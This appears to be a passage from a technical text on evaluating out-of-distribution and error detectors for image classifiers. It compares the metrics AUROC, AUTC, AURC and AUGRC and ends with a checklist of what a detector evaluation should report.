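ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.899. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images to set the threshold instead, the share it missed fell to 17%, but false alarms rose to nearly 20%.

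The table also includes their proposed measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds, so it is low when ID scores are close to 0 and OOD scores are close to 1. They argue that a detector with a low AUTC is easier to use because many thresholds would work. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC, but SNGP has the better AUTC.

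A serious weakness of AUTC is that it depends only on the mean ID score and the mean OOD score, not on how much the two sets of scores overlap. Averaging the false-alarm rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the mean ID score, and averaging the miss rate gives 1 minus the mean OOD score, so AUTC is half of (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score). If every ID input scores 0.45 and every OOD input scores 0.55, the detector separates them perfectly, but its AUTC is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a random detector. Stretching the scale so that those scores become 0 and 1 lowers the AUTC to 0 without changing any decision. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such rescaling, and their recommendation to report results at a fixed threshold as well is more useful than the new measure.

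### Comparing detectors by the failures they prevent

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) agrees with Guérin and colleagues that researchers should test a detector against error labels if it is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes.

Because error labels change with the classifier, a method can raise AUROC while making the classifier worse. Suppose somebody retrains the cat-or-dog classifier to give better confidence values, but the only effect is that it now gets the half-hidden dog wrong, still with a confidence of 0.55. The classifier is less accurate, but the new error is easy to detect because no other image has lower confidence, so the AUROC for errors rises from 0.56 to 0.80.

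Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which counts both the errors a classifier makes and the detector's ability to filter them out. It is calculated as follows:

1. Sort the inputs from most to least confident.
2. Keep only the first input and record the error rate, then keep the first two, and so on until all are included.
3. Average the error rates. A lower result is better.

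For the eight images, the error rate is 0 with one image included, 1/2 with two, 1/3 with three, and 4/8 with all eight. The AURC, which is the average over all eight counts, is 0.41. The best possible ordering of the same answers would give 0.18. After the harmful retraining, AURC rises to 0.43, correctly reflecting the harm.

The ranking of real detectors also changed with the measure. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a higher AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a simpler method that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. The averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the simpler method had the better AURC on ordinary test images from both datasets.

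Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from several research fields on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. No published method beat plain confidence on all of these. Detectors designed for OOD inputs were best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data. For example, with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on a test with new classes from Tiny ImageNet (an AURC of 0.185 against 0.208), but worse on corrupted images (0.016 against 0.010).

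Rounding may partly explain why earlier papers found confidence easy to beat. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, which makes many inputs tie. The vision transformer's AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers to 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, a difference that could reverse many published comparisons.

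*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC fails several requirements for a sound overall measure. One difficulty is that a few confident errors can dominate the average. In the eight images, the wolf alone produces an error rate of 50% as soon as two images are kept. The paper proposes a variant, AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of accepted inputs, so the wolf contributes one error in eight.

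Neither measure removes the need to choose. Both average over every threshold, including ones that no operator would use, and both depend on the mix of inputs in the test. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified ID images out of their new-class tests because those errors would have obscured the result they wanted to see. Leaving them out is sensible, but it changes which inputs count in the evaluation.

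### What a test should report

To judge a detector's score, readers need some facts about how the test was made. Evidence supports including most of the items below, but carrying them out often requires judgement.

1. **The labelling rule and the reason for it.** This is a judgement about purpose. No experiment can decide whether a drawing of a dog should trigger an alarm.
2. **The model that the labels depend on, if any.** The evidence is strong, as the error labels for ImageNet-R showed.
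3. **The cutoff, and results under other cutoffs.** The regression results support this, since a very strict cutoff made a good detector look poor. Which cutoffs are worth trying depends on the errors a user can tolerate.
4. **Results under at least two rules, with everything else unchanged.** The same distance score ranged from useless to perfect under four rules on the diffusion data, and error labels changed the ranking of runtime monitors. Two is a practical minimum, and the choice of the second rule is a judgement. A rule that almost always agrees with the first adds little.
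5. **An audit for contamination on both sides.** Most of Places turned out to show ID content, and De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet. ID sets need checking as well. With a strong classifier, the best detector flagged about 230 of the 655 OOD images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, roughly one "false alarm" in eleven would be correct. What to do with images that annotators cannot agree on remains a judgement.
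6. **Anything that the labels, the test images and the detector have in common.** This includes a shared model, shared training data, a model used to select the images, and any OOD data used for tuning. ImageNet-O and OD-test show how large the effect can be. Complete independence is rarely possible, so researchers have to judge how much dependence is acceptable, but they can always disclose it.
7. **Results at a threshold fixed in advance, with the expected share of OOD inputs.** The arithmetic of false alarms makes the case for this one. The share itself is usually a guess, so a range is better than a single figure, and only the operator can say what a missed input or a false alarm costs.
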